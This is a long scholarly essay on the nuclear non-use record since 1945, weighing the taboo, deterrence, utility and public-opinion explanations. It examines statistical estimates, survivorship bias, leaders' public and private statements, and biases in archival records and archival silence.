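The first two rows conflict less than they seem to. Ten occasions in 81 years is about one every eight years, and a risk of 8 per cent every eight years is about 1 per cent a year. The 1.2 per cent figure offers some reassurance that next year will be peaceful. The lower rows are more relevant to predicting what a leader will do with a strong reason to attack and no fear of reprisal, and from those cases we cannot rule out a risk of one in four.

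Both calculations assume that the risk was the same in every trial and that the trials were independent. Neither assumption is likely to be true. The risk was surely higher during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 than in October 1995. If a tradition of non-use has been growing stronger, the average over 81 years overstates today's risk. But one attack would make that average useless if the tradition is as fragile as Schelling feared.

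Laplace's rule also assumes that, before seeing any data, we thought every level of risk from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. This assumption affects the estimate moderately with 81 trials and very strongly with three. The starting date also matters, because the count begins just after the only nuclear attacks in history. If we include 1945 as one more trial, in which nuclear weapons were used, the estimates roughly double, to 2.4 per cent a year and 15 per cent for each of the serious occasions.

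Even a long record without an attack is weak evidence that the risk is tiny. The chance of 81 years without an attack would be about 37 per cent if the true risk were 1.2 per cent a year, and about 92 per cent if it were 0.1 per cent. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2.5, much lower than for the invented private memo in the example of Bayes' rule. The arithmetic also doesn't favour one explanation over another, because a risk of 0.1 per cent is just as compatible with universal horror at the weapons as with nobody finding a use for them.

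Survivorship bias is a further difficulty. Collier and Mahoney's *Insights and Pitfalls* begins with the stern warnings that scholars of comparative politics have received about selection bias, which arises when the way cases enter a study distorts its results. Researchers usually select the cases, but here some may be missing because nobody would have survived to study them. If a thousand planets like ours each faced a 5 per cent risk every year of a nuclear war with no survivors, about 16 would still have people after 81 years. The historians on all 16 would have a perfect record of non-use to explain, and Laplace's rule would lead them all to estimate the annual risk at 1.2 per cent.

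One can answer that people are more likely to find themselves alive in a safe world than in a dangerous one, so survival is still some evidence of safety, though philosophers disagree about how much. Survivorship bias is severe for crises between the superpowers, which might have ended in general war, but deterrence is already a good explanation for non-use in those crises. The bias is probably small for the cases that deterrence explains less well. For example, if a small nuclear weapon had been used against Iraqi troops in the desert, political scientists would have survived to study it.

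### Democracies and autocracies

Tannenwald's cases are all wars fought by the United States, so they cannot show whether democracy contributed to the restraint. She acknowledges that an open society with a strong sense of its own humanitarian values may be an "easier" case for a norm to influence. She thinks the taboo probably operates in other Western democracies too, because most of them, with the possible exception of France, have been more anti-nuclear than the United States. She says that research would be needed to find out whether it operates in autocracies.

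The outcomes do not show that democracy makes states less likely to use nuclear weapons. The only state that has used them was a democracy, and in surveys after the war 80 per cent of Americans approved. Three autocracies, the Soviet Union (later Russia), China and North Korea, have held nuclear weapons for nearly 160 years in total without using one, though some would not count Russia in the 1990s as an autocracy. China fought Vietnam in 1979 with conventional weapons. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and made nuclear threats but did not carry them out. Deterrence is a plausible reason in that case, because the West supported Ukraine. Neither democracies nor autocracies have used nuclear weapons in an attack since 1945, so no statistical method can find a difference between their rates of use.

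The Soviet war in Afghanistan is especially hard to reconcile with the view that voters or liberal values prevent nuclear use. Valentine cites estimates that Soviet forces killed about 1.25 million Afghans, 9 per cent of the population, and reports that they bombed villages as punishment and used chemical weapons. Soviet leaders faced no free elections and little open protest. Neither concern for civilians nor fear of losing office explains why they did not use nuclear weapons in that war.

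Democracy may still have mattered, because the same result can have different causes in different countries. An American president may have held back because he feared the voters, and a Soviet general because he saw no suitable target. In her 2005 article Tannenwald also gives much of the credit for the taboo to a worldwide anti-nuclear movement and to states without nuclear weapons, and says that the American government at first opposed creating the taboo. A movement like that needs countries where people can organise freely. But this argument is about how a norm spreads, so it gives little reason to forecast that an elected government will restrain itself over AI when no such movement exists.

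### Studying advocates instead of attacks

Because nuclear use has varied so little in history, many researchers create variation through experiments and simulations. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article on the logics of non-use, describes a second wave of scholarship that relies heavily on survey experiments and simulated crises. Valentine still uses archives. He points out that leaders have never ordered a nuclear attack since 1945, but their enthusiasm for one has ranged from stern protest to strident support, so he tries to explain advocacy of nuclear use instead of use itself.

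Valentine scores each official's private statements from 0 to 3. A score of 0 means the official rejected nuclear use without weighing any benefits, 1 that he was unsure, 2 that he would support it under certain conditions, and 3 that he supported it in the present situation. Valentine's own theory is that leaders favour nuclear use to the extent that they expect it to be decisive, either by settling the war on good terms or by preventing a grave loss. An indecisive attack would make the state look incompetent and frighten off its allies. He then sets out what each theory should predict as the war changes.

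| Situation in the war | Valentine's prediction from the taboo | Valentine's prediction from decisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| A battlefield target suits nuclear weapons | Oppose | Oppose |
| Strikes on enemy forces could deny them victory | Oppose | Support on conditions |
| Strikes could punish the enemy into yielding | Oppose | Support on conditions |
| The war is in stalemate | Oppose | Oppose |
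| A major strategic loss threatens | Oppose | Support on conditions |
| Defeat is near | Unsure | Support |

Valentine finds that advocacy of nuclear use rose as conditions came closer to those in which leaders thought the weapons would work, such as when massed enemy troops had the upper hand or air bases had to be destroyed quickly. During the Korean War, the United States became more willing to use them while the Soviet arsenal was growing, the opposite of what we would expect if fear of retaliation were restraining it. He also finds that soldiers tend to be keen on nuclear weapons early in a country's nuclear history and then lose interest, while civilian leaders' interest fluctuates, a pattern that a taboo spreading evenly through society should not produce. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, members of George W. Bush's administration were more interested in small nuclear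 weapons than their generals were.

This is useful evidence against the idea that nuclear use became unthinkable for everyone. It is weaker evidence against Tannenwald, who claims only that the taboo made use less likely. Officials who share an aversion to nuclear use may still become more willing to overcome it as defeat approaches. Testing her claim against his would mean checking whether advocacy was lower than the military situation alone would justify, which a scale from 0 to 3 cannot measure.

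Valentine also interprets silence too readily in his own favor. When later officials do not discuss nuclear weapons at all, he attributes this to mature doctrine and says that defenders of the taboo must first prove that moral constraints shaped the doctrine, but he would equally have to prove that they did not. He also counts leaders' worry about losing allies as part of a calculation of power, though under the definitions used here much of it belongs to the opinion explanation. His finding that the taboo played no significant part is therefore partly a result of how he sorted the evidence.

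The Soviet case has a more basic problem. Valentine could not apply his method to it, because nobody in the leadership seems to have considered nuclear use and so there was no variation in advocacy. He had selected Afghanistan as a war without a credible threat of nuclear retaliation, but his main explanation for why Soviet leaders never considered nuclear use is that they believed the United States was looking for an excuse to strike. If he is right that they believed this, even mistakenly, then Afghanistan is partly a case of deterrence and should not be in his sample or on Tannenwald's list of wars that deterrence cannot explain.

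Advocating a nuclear attack is also different from ordering one. Only the president can authorise an American nuclear attack, so a general's enthusiasm may reveal little about what the president would do. No amount of advocacy has led to an attack since 1945, so we have not observed how much would be enough. Rival explanations of non-use can also imply different evidence about how decisions were made, even if every decision ended the same way. Valentine's claim that theories of non-use are unfalsifiable because the outcome never varies therefore overstates the case for studying advocacy instead.

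### A norm that collapsed

Another way to gain variation is to study a different prohibition that failed. In *How Durable is the Nuclear Weapons Taboo?*, Gibbons and Lieber (2018) use the twentieth-century norm against strategic bombing, which is the bombing of an enemy's cities and industry far from the battlefield. They argue that how long a norm is likely to last depends on whether its basis is moral or strategic, and they test the predictions for each on the history of bombing. They conclude that the norm of nuclear non-use is much more fragile than most analysts think.

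In the first year of the Second World War, Britain and Germany largely refrained from bombing each other's cities. This reciprocal restraint lasted into the summer of 1940, then broke down quickly. Within five years the Allies were burning whole cities, and leaders who might have condemned this a decade earlier had come to regard it as normal. A scholar in early 1940 who inferred from the months of restraint that the norm was strong would have been proved wrong by the autumn.

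The comparison holds only to the extent that the norms were similar. *Most Humane of All Weapons*, a study of air power and precision doctrine, argues that there was no settled rule to break. Between the wars, some people held that air forces should spare civilians, while others thought that threatening to brutalise them was more ethical because it would end wars quickly or prevent them. A contested norm should collapse more easily than one that officials have taken for granted for decades. The technology of the time also made restraint harder. A British report of August 1941 found that only one in three of the aircraft that attacked their targets got within five miles of them, so a large city was one of the few things a bomber was likely to hit. Modern commanders have precise conventional weapons, so they do not face the same pressure to use nuclear ones.

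The histories of wartime bombing and nuclear non-use also have opposite biases. A RAND study of how the Second World War escalated to indiscriminate bombing warns that a single war in which restraint failed is a poor guide to what makes restraint succeed. A great-power war in which leaders resisted the pressure to escalate might have revealed causes of restraint that were missing or hidden in that one. Researchers studying nuclear non-use since 1945 have only successes to examine, so they are likely to miss whatever would make restraint fail.

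The bombing of cities and the use of atomic weapons are not independent cases, because the first helped to cause the second. Tannenwald argues that by August 1945 the bombing of cities had erased the distinction between conventional and atomic attack, which is largely why Truman's advisers saw no great moral problem in Hiroshima. But the comparison does draw attention to a gap in the nuclear record. The norm against bombing cities collapsed in a total war between great powers, and no nuclear-armed state has fought such a war since 1945.

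## What leaders said in public, in memoirs and in private

Four wars are too few to show why American leaders did not use nuclear weapons, so much of the case for the taboo rests on what officials said. In her 1999 article, Tannenwald specified what she would expect officials to say if each explanation were true.

If only material factors mattered, officials should discuss only practical matters, such as the risk of escalation, the supply of bombs, the price of the alternatives and the effect on American interests, and not whether a nuclear strike would be right. If a taboo also mattered, the records should contain taboo talk as well. An official might mention the taboo as a practical drawback, because other people believe in it and would punish him for breaking it. Or he might reject nuclear use in itself, because it is wrong or because "we just don't do things like this".

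A leader's outright rejection of nuclear use distinguishes the explanations better than a warning about its consequences. A warning that allies would be furious also fits the opinion explanation, and Tannenwald's list of material factors includes some kinds of pressure from public opinion. She also accepts that a very strong taboo might become an assumption nobody voices, so finding that leaders rarely mentioned the taboo would not clearly count against her explanation.

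Tannenwald points out that even officials who resented the nuclear taboo reported it. This is her reply to realists who might dismiss taboo talk as "cheap talk", meaning statements a speaker can make without consequence. Dulles wanted the United States to be free to use nuclear weapons, so he had little reason to invent an obstacle. Alexander Haig, a general who helped plan escalation in Vietnam under President Nixon, thought moral inhibitions weakened deterrence, yet he wrote in 1992 that the moral argument against nuclear use "took on the force of religious belief" among Americans. The taboo probably had some force if people who disliked it said it constrained them.

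This is a good argument, but critics of the taboo were not always speaking against their own interests. General James Gavin, who promoted small nuclear weapons in the 1950s, later wrote that Korea had offered worthwhile targets in 1950 "if we had had the moral courage" to attack them. Blaming other people's scruples was more comfortable for him than conceding that the weapons might not have worked. A critic's complaint also shows only that he believed others objected, not that the decision-maker thought nuclear use was wrong.

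### Colin Powell's reasons

*Atomic Aversion*, the survey study by Press, Sagan and Valentino, raises three problems with relying on leaders' words. The same statement often fits several explanations. Leaders may shape public statements and memoirs to make themselves look good. What they said in past crises also does not show what they would do if they had stronger reasons to use nuclear weapons. Colin Powell's account of the Gulf War illustrates all three problems.

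In October 1990, Powell told Cheney that they should not even think about nuclear weapons, and added, "You know we're not going to let that genie loose." Tannenwald counts this as a reference to the taboo. Refusing even to think about something does sound like obeying a taboo, but the genie comment sounds more like concern about precedent, because nobody can get a genie back into the bottle.

Powell's memoir also gives a practical reason. Cheney still wanted to see the options, and the resulting study found that seriously damaging one armoured division spread out in the desert would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. Powell's account contains evidence for the taboo, precedent and utility explanations. The order of events helps a little in separating them, because if he objected before he saw the study, its findings cannot have been his original reason, though an experienced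 general might have guessed them.

However, Powell is our only source for the order of events. He published the memoir in 1995, while he was considering a run for president, and both the principled reason and the practical one reflect well on him. He also writes that he had the study destroyed, so nobody can compare it with his description.

The episode also doesn't show what Powell or President Bush would have done in a worse war. Bush privately decided not to answer a chemical attack with nuclear weapons, but that decision was never tested, and he had overwhelming conventional forces. Other officials made exceptions for more desperate situations. Dean Rusk, secretary of state under Kennedy and Johnson, wrote that he would never have taken part in ordering a nuclear first strike, except possibly against a massive Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Haig also thought a president might use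 nuclear weapons in that case. Their statements are evidence of restraint in wars that the United States could tolerate losing.

Other statements from the Gulf War have similar weaknesses. The CIA director, William Webster, said that people would see a breach of the taboo as "appalling". This predicts other people's reactions, so it supports the opinion explanation at least as well as the taboo explanation. John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, reportedly said "we just don't do things like that", which matches Tannenwald's description of taboo talk almost word for word. But her source is a March 1992 interview, apparently with someone in a policy planning office rather than Sununu. A White House official also told her that, to his knowledge, nuclear use never came up during the crisis. Memoirs later revealed that Cheney had raised it and Bush had made a decision about it, though the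 official may have been honest and just not present for those discussions.

### Who was listening

A statement's reliability as evidence of the speaker's motive depends largely on who he thought was listening and what he stood to gain. The table ranks six kinds of statement from least to most reliable.

| Kind of statement | Expected audience | Main reason to distort | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
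| Public speech | Enemies, allies and voters | To frighten some of them and reassure others | Eisenhower's bullet remark, 1955 |
| Memoir | Readers and historians | To look wise now that the outcome is known | Powell on the Gulf War |
| Later interview | A scholar or journalist who can ask questions | To protect a reputation; memory also fades | Robert McNamara on Vietnam, 1997 |
| Minuted meeting | Colleagues, and later readers of the file | To win the argument | Eisenhower and Dulles, 1953 |
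| Secret recording | The people in the room | To impress or provoke them | Nixon and Kissinger, 1972 |
| Remark against the speaker's interest, in any setting | Varies | Little, if the remark really hurts him | Dulles on weapons the country could not use |

This ranking is only a rough guide, because a public admission that damages the speaker may be better evidence than a private boast. Historians also have to compare statements made to very different audiences, whereas researchers who count the reasons players give in war games can at least keep the audience the same.

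A reliable statement may still not be very informative. McNamara, secretary of defense during much of the Vietnam War, insisted at a 1997 conference that world opinion had nothing to do with the decision not to use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and said, "We thought it was wrong." Tannenwald finds the denial implausible, because public opinion influenced so many other decisions about the war, but she still treats his words as evidence of conviction. If McNamara understated the role of opinion to sound principled, however, his claim to have acted on principle is also less credible.

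A record from November 1964 is more trustworthy, because McNamara did not yet have a reputation over Vietnam to repair. In a discussion of military options, he said he could not imagine a case in which the government would consider nuclear weapons. But the remark doesn't include a reason, so we cannot tell from it whether he thought nuclear use was wrong, useless or politically impossible.

### Eisenhower and Dulles in the minutes

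The 1953 minutes of the National Security Council, the president's main forum for discussing foreign and military policy, are among the best records of American leaders seriously discussing nuclear use. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 131st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) covers a meeting on 11 February, three weeks after Eisenhower took office. He suggested considering small atomic weapons against the area around Kaesong, where Chinese and North Korean troops were massing. If the allies objected, he said, the United States might ask them to supply three or more extra divisions instead. At the same meeting, Dulles discussed the "moral problem" and made his remark about the "false distinction".

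The minutes may not record Dulles's exact words, because S. Everett Gleason, of the Council's staff, drafted them the next day as a general account of the main points. Tannenwald quotes "This moral problem" as Dulles's own words, but Gleason's summary in the minutes reads "the moral problem". Dulles may have said "moral", or Gleason may have chosen the word to describe a longer speech.

The same caution applies to the most famous remark about the nuclear taboo. On 31 March 1953 the Council met seven civilian consultants, chiefly to discuss cutting the cost of national security. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Special Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records that one consultant, Deane Malott, argued for using a couple of atomic weapons in Korea. Eisenhower replied that perhaps they should, but that the effect would be very serious on the allies,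 who expected to be the battleground in an atomic war. He and Dulles then agreed that "the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons" would somehow have to be destroyed.

Gleason drafted this summary a week after the meeting, so the word "tabu" could be his rather than Dulles's. However, Tannenwald quotes the minutes of another meeting that October, in which Dulles again wanted to remove "the taboo". Dulles therefore more likely used the word himself, unless a note-taker added it both times.

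Dulles also admitted on 31 March that the United States could not use an atomic bomb "in the present state of world opinion", and wanted to make every effort to change that opinion. The Office of the Historian's printed text stops there, but a fuller copy, the National Security Archive's *Discussion at Special Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), includes his reason for wanting this, which was that the country was spending vast sums on "weapons we cannot use". The government kept that clause secret until December 1996, presumably because it would have undermined American threats.

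Dulles's admission is the strongest evidence in the exchange, because it contradicted the impression he wanted to give in public. Even so, at a meeting about budgets, complaining of money wasted on unusable weapons was a good way to win support for making them usable. The admission strongly favours the opinion explanation over the deterrence and utility explanations, but it gives no sign that he thought nuclear use was wrong.

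Eisenhower's private remarks also help answer Schelling's question of whether he disparaged the taboo or only pretended to. At another meeting that spring, recorded in minutes published by the Office of the Historian, he argued that atomic weapons might be "cheaper, dollar-wise" than conventional ones against enemy dugouts in Korea. On 31 March he conceded that there were few good tactical targets but still thought using atomic weapons could be worth the cost. These discussions were secret, so he was not trying to frighten Moscow. The simplest reading is that he really did want to treat the weapons as ordinary ones, though he might have been testing his advisers.

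### Sounding willing and sounding moral

Eisenhower and Dulles did not say in public how constrained they felt. In December 1954, during a crisis with China, Dulles told reporters that American policy would gradually come to include atomic weapons as conventional weapons for battlefield use. A year earlier, according to minutes published by the Office of the Historian, he had told the National Security Council that Britain and France were resisting "normalizing" the use of atomic weapons. In May 1957 he told the Council that world opinion was not ready for nuclear weapons in local wars, and that using them would make the United States look like a ruthless military power, as Germany had been.

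Leaders who want to deter an enemy have reason to sound willing to use nuclear weapons, because a threat works only if the enemy believes it. A historian who relied on their public speeches would therefore underestimate how constrained they felt. Eisenhower's 1963 memoir has a similar bias. He wrote that he would not have let any "world-wide gentleman's agreement" limit him in Korea. This fits his belief that he had been ready to force an end to the war, but the minutes show him worrying about the allies.

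Nixon believed that nuclear threats had ended the Korean War, and his "madman theory" was that enemies would give in if they thought he was reckless enough to do anything. The Independent's *Nixon wanted to drop nuclear bomb on Vietnam* recounts a taped conversation from the spring of 1972. Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, was going through options for escalating the war in Vietnam when Nixon said, "I'd rather use the nuclear bomb." Kissinger replied that it "would just be too much", and Nixon asked whether the idea bothered him and told him to think big. The newspaper could not tell whether Nixon was serious or trying to provoke Kissinger. The historian Stanley Karnow told CBS News that he doubted using the bomb was ever a real option.

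Nixon knew about the recorder, although Kissinger did not, and Nixon might also have wanted to look tough in front of Kissinger. Elsewhere on the tapes he scolded Kissinger for worrying too much about civilian casualties. His remark about the bomb is weak evidence that he would have used it. It more strongly suggests that he felt no need to avoid the subject, which counts against the idea that every president found nuclear use unthinkable. Kissinger's reply is even harder to interpret, because "too much" could mean immoral, militarily excessive or politically disastrous.

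Nixon and Kissinger later contradicted each other. In 1985 Nixon told *Time* magazine that he had considered using nuclear weapons four times as president, once to end the Vietnam War. The claim made him sound formidable. Kissinger publicly denied that the government had considered using them in any concrete crisis, which made both men sound responsible.

For years the evidence about Nixon and Kissinger's planning in 1969 was mostly hearsay. Tannenwald writes that, according to Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, Kissinger lobbied for nuclear options that year. But the National Security Archive attributes the claim to someone else's account of what Haldeman said in 1970. Winston Lord, one of Kissinger's aides, said it was beyond his comprehension that they would even think of it, but added that they would not have gone out of their way to calm Vietnamese fears.

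In *Nixon White House Considered Nuclear Options Against North Vietnam, Declassified Documents Reveal*, Burr and Kimball (2006) published papers that appear to confirm that Nixon and Kissinger discussed using tactical nuclear weapons, though this does not show that they intended to use them. The newsletter Trench Art, summarising a later book by the same researchers, reports that Washington does not seem to have seriously considered dropping the bomb on North Vietnam, but that Nixon wanted Hanoi and Moscow to think he would. Nixon's and Kissinger's diaries might settle how serious they were, but Kimball and Burr (2018) found that both were still closed to researchers.

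The first Bush administration also sounded more willing to use nuclear weapons than it was. In January 1991 it subtly threatened Saddam Hussein with nuclear weapons, a policy that Secretary of State James Baker later called "calculated ambiguity", although Bush had decided the month before not to use them. The bluff was not well hidden, since a *Washington Post* headline on 7 January announced that the United States had ruled out using nuclear and chemical weapons in the Gulf.

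Leaders also care about their reputations, which gives them the opposite incentive, to sound moral. This incentive is strongest after a crisis, when there is no longer an enemy to frighten and the leader's place in history is at stake. McNamara's statement in 1997 is an example, and Rusk's recollection that Truman never spent an instant thinking about an all-out atomic war on China may be another. The incentive makes it harder to measure the growth of the taboo by comparing what officials said in 1953 with what they said in the 1990s. Later officials may have believed in the taboo more strongly, or they may only have found that moral language won more approval.

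### Can insincere moral language restrain a leader?

Moral language earns approval only if other people take the norm seriously. Scholars of norm contestation, who study how disputes over a rule strengthen or weaken it, argue that this is why even insincere appeals to a norm can have real effects. If a leader claims to find nuclear weapons abhorrent and later wants to use them, critics can hold him to his earlier words, and he has to explain why he changed his mind or look like a hypocrite. Tannenwald makes a related point by quoting the sociologists William and Dorothy Thomas, who held that situations people define as real have real consequences.

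Dulles's campaign against the taboo shows how this might work. In 1953 the State Department wanted to reduce the "moral stigma" attached to atomic weapons, and Dulles spent several years making the case in public. In *Foreign Affairs* in October 1957, he argued that using nuclear weapons need not cause vast destruction, because newer ones could confine their effects to chosen targets. His defense of small weapons accepted the critics' premise that vast destruction was unacceptable. This made the largest weapons harder to justify, and it left him open to criticism if the small ones turned out to be less precise than he had promised.

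By the end of the decade the campaign had failed. In August 1958 Eisenhower remarked that the new thermonuclear weapons were not as powerful as world opinion. That year, under public pressure, the United States joined Britain and the Soviet Union in a moratorium on nuclear tests. Neither Eisenhower nor Dulles had come to share the taboo, and Dulles still expected attitudes to change eventually.

This is good evidence that other people's moral beliefs can constrain leaders who do not share them, but weaker evidence that leaders become bound by their own insincere statements, because Eisenhower and Dulles mostly argued against the taboo. A clear example of the latter would be a leader who claimed a horror of nuclear weapons he did not feel, later wanted to use them, and held back because of what he had said. Johnson's 1964 speech about the years without a nuclear attack might have bound him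 in this way, but if he meant it, his restraint would not be evidence about insincere statements.

This kind of restraint also depends on other people finding out. Tannenwald sees little reason to think that Nixon would have refrained from using tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam if he could have used them secretly, the way he bombed Cambodia. Nobody can hide a nuclear explosion on a battlefield for long, but a state might be able to hide its use of AI to sabotage or manipulate a rival.

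## What reaches the archives and what silence in them means

In 1953 Dulles complained about "weapons we cannot use." Scholars can argue about this remark only because a note-taker wrote it down, the government kept and later released the notes, and a researcher found the fuller copy and quoted it. If he had made the remark in a corridor, it would probably have left no trace.

Each of these steps loses material in ways that can favour one explanation of non-use over another, whereas random losses would only make the record thinner.

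The bias begins with what officials write down. Lee (2016) points out in *The Library of Babel Problem* that controversial matters lead to submissions and appeals, so they leave more paper than routine ones, just as divorces leave a fuller record than happy marriages. The word "tabu" got into the minutes in 1953 because Eisenhower and Dulles wanted to destroy the taboo. If everyone in a later administration had accepted it, nobody would have needed to bring it up. Mentions of the taboo might therefore peak while officials still dispute it and fall as they come to accept it.

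Officials also choose what to keep. Powell had the study of nuclear options in the Gulf destroyed, and we know about it only because he said so. The *records management policy* of Britain's Ministry of Defence is to preserve records of historical value and dispose of the rest once they are no longer useful. A paper about an option that nobody pursued could easily look disposable. Even accidental losses aren't entirely random. Lee mentions the 1945 Allied air raid on Potsdam, which burned the German army's archives but spared some papers that officials had already moved to safety.

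### What the United States has released

American law requires the State Department to publish a thorough record of major foreign policy decisions within 30 years, in a series called *Foreign Relations of the United States*. The Office of the Historian printed the 1953 minutes there. According to the State Department's *Report to Congress on The Foreign Relations of the United States*, dated February 2026, 46 volumes were in declassification review, 25 of them for five years or more. Agencies are supposed to finish a review in 120 days, but many take a decade or longer. The first of 33 planned volumes on George H. W. Bush's presidency came out in 2025 and covers arms talks with Moscow. So 35 years after Bush decided not to answer a chemical attack with nuclear weapons, the series had no volume on the Gulf War.

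Nuclear records are harder to declassify than other secret records. "Restricted Data" is mainly information about designing and building the weapons. "Formerly Restricted Data", still secret despite its name, concerns their military side, such as stockpiles and storage sites. *Protection against inadvertent release of restricted data and formerly restricted data*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires officials to check records page by page before declassifying them, unless a record is highly unlikely to contain either kind. If they find any, the record stays secret until the Secretary of Energy agrees to its release. The State Department complains that reviews of Formerly Restricted Data lag even when the technology is obsolete, and that the Energy Department and parts of the Pentagon have refused to release information that meets the government's own criteria.

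The checks find very little protected data. Aftergood (2006), in *Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Nuclear Info*, reports that the Energy Department reviewed more than 150,000 pages at the National Archives and withdrew the 115 it found to contain protected data, most often the locations of old weapons depots.

These rules probably distort the evidence about motives. An adviser's warning that the allies would be outraged contains no nuclear data, so the government can release it long before a staff study of how many weapons it would take to destroy an armoured division. The utility explanation depends on such studies. The released record may therefore make leaders look more worried about morality and opinion, and less about military results, than they were. The government also withheld Dulles's admission for decades, although it contained nothing technical, which creates some bias in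 the other direction.

Released records can also be withdrawn. The National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* (2025) describes how the State Department removed 15 pages from a volume it had already published, the first known deletion of its kind. The pages concerned a 1983 NATO exercise that could have led to a nuclear exchange. Other records are still being declassified. The National Archives' *NDC Release Lists* (2026) include 107 entries that completed the process between April and September 2026, though some may need further review before anyone can read them.

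### Four boxes out of 174

The American National Archives hold more than 10 billion pages, so researchers read a tiny fraction of what is open. *Archives and Inference* (Darnton 2018) examines how three political scientists chose their sources in a dispute about the American entry into the Second World War. Marc Trachtenberg and John Schuessler argue that President Franklin Roosevelt deliberately provoked Japan and Germany in 1941 to bring a reluctant public into the war. Dan Reiter argues that Roosevelt tried to deter Japan and stayed within the limits of public opinion. Both sides had strong but contradictory quotations from good sources.

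One important series in Roosevelt's presidential library has 174 boxes, all online. Between them, the three scholars cited documents from four boxes and didn't explain why they had chosen those. The historian Robert Dallek had used about 24 boxes. The scholars also disagreed about what Roosevelt told Churchill when they met off Newfoundland in August 1941. The scholars cited the diaries of four Americans, none of whom attended that meeting, although at least thirty people did.

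The published documents were no safer to rely on. All three scholars used a State Department collection on Japan that was released in 1943, during the war. According to its preface, it leaves out American dealings with third countries. None of the three cited the 922-page volume for 1941 that concentrates on China, although one theory in the dispute was that the war began over China.

Darnton offers eight guidelines, most of which ask scholars to explain how they searched as well as what they found. Scholars should list the boxes and folders they examined, including the useless ones, and say why they looked there. They should work out which offices ought to hold the evidence, based on how the government made its decisions. When they find a striking document, they should also read the replies to it and what its author wrote before and after it.

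Darnton tested this advice on the letters of Harold Ickes, Roosevelt's interior secretary, which both sides had cited. On 23 June 1941 Ickes wrote that an oil embargo on Japan might make it easy to get into the war, which looks like good evidence of a plot. Darnton read the rest of the folder, 196 page images in all. Within days Roosevelt had rebuked Ickes for meddling in foreign affairs, and Ickes had offered to resign as petroleum coordinator. On 1 July Roosevelt told him how important it was to help keep the peace in the Pacific. Ickes was not involved in making foreign policy, so his letter is poor evidence of what Roosevelt intended. Darnton concludes that the folder counts against the deception theory but cannot settle the dispute.

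The same problem could easily affect research on nuclear non-use. Many of the best-known quotations from the Eisenhower years come from *Foreign Relations*, which the State Department compiles. Darnton warns that the department may not be an authority on military policy. Scholars who search the series will find plenty of worry about allies, but the Joint Chiefs' files are a better source for arguments about targets.

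Keyword searches are particularly bad for studying silence. A search for "atomic" finds records of meetings where people talked about atomic weapons and misses those where they might have but didn't. Lee recommends deciding what to read before starting. For a given war, that could mean reading every paper that set out military options and counting how many included a nuclear one.

### How much silence is worth

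Silence in the archives is usually some evidence that a discussion did not take place. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a record would have been to reach us if the discussion had taken place. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo, who write about interviews, repeat the standard warning not to mistake absence of evidence for evidence of absence, which is sound but a little too strong.

Suppose that officials discussed a nuclear option. The chance that someone recorded the discussion is 0.7, the chance that the government kept the record is 0.8, and the chance that it has released it is 0.5. These numbers are invented, and each assumes that the record survived the previous step. A researcher who reads everything available would see the record with probability

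0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.28

So the chance of finding nothing is 72 per cent if the discussion took place and 100 per cent if it did not. The likelihood ratio in favour of "never discussed" is 1/0.72, or about 1.4. After finding nothing, someone who started at even odds should think it 58 per cent likely that officials never discussed the option.

| Situation (invented numbers) | Chance of seeing a real discussion | Likelihood ratio from silence | Probability it never happened, from even odds |
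|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 28% | 1.4 | 58% |
| The researcher reads only half of the relevant released files | 14% | 1.2 | 54% |
| Officials avoided taking notes, so the chance of a record is 0.2 | 8% | 1.1 | 52% |
| Recording, keeping and release each have a chance of 0.95 | 86% | 7 | 88% |

Silence is therefore strong evidence only when the records are nearly complete. Silence in several archives is stronger evidence than silence in one, but only slightly stronger if every office was under the same order not to record the matter.

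The third row of the table reflects the main advice of Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte (2021) in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Missing Data*, which is to ask how the people involved decided whether to leave traces of what they did and why. A gap in the record does not count against an explanation if it implies that those people would have hidden their actions, but the gap is a problem if the explanation implies that they had no reason to hide anything.

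Some explanations of non-use give presidents more reason than others to keep records out of the archives. If public opinion restrained presidents, we should expect missing minutes, because a president who fears the voters has good reason to keep even a preliminary discussion off paper, especially after the uproar over Truman's slip at a press conference in 1950. A president who thinks the weapons are militarily useless has less reason to hide a study that agrees with him, although he might suppress it to keep his threats believable.

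Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte suggest two other ways to handle missing records. Researchers can look outside the case for evidence that people behave as the explanation assumes, for example by watching how experienced officials react to a nuclear option in a war game. They can also state what role each step plays in their causal argument, so that missing evidence for a minor step does not discredit the whole explanation.

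### A taboo nobody mentions

The calculation above is about whether officials discussed an option, but testing the taboo explanation also requires knowing why they didn't, which is harder to establish. Tannenwald argues that by 1991 officials took the norm for granted. A taboo that everyone has absorbed leaves no debate to record, but neither does an option that everyone considers useless, such as a cavalry charge today. Since both explanations predict silence, finding it gives a likelihood ratio close to 1 between them, even with access to every archive in Washington.

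Other kinds of record might distinguish a taboo from lack of utility. For example, a staff paper might list six ways to destroy an enemy's airfields, including two that the planners dismiss as impractical, but no nuclear option, in the same year that a weapons laboratory finds that a small nuclear weapon would do the job best. The planners were evidently willing to list bad ideas, so if they merely thought nuclear weapons useless, they would probably have listed them and explained why. Suppose the chance of leaving the option out is 30 per cent if they thought it useless and 90 per cent if they thought it unthinkable. The omission then favours the taboo over lack of utility by 3 to 1.

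A scholar would first have to rule out some more ordinary possibilities. The planners may never have seen the laboratory's study. They may have put the nuclear option in a separate annex that is still secret, since governments often restrict nuclear plans to fewer readers. Or they may have feared a leak, which would support the opinion explanation. The laboratory's study is also the kind of document most likely to stay secret under American rules.

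The responses people got when they broke the silence are also evidence. A newcomer who asks about an option should get figures in reply if it is merely useless, and a rebuke or an embarrassed change of subject if it is taboo. When Cheney asked in 1990, he got both, first Powell's remark about not even thinking about nukes and then a study. The study makes it hard to argue that the option was literally unthinkable, but Powell's first reaction still needs explaining.

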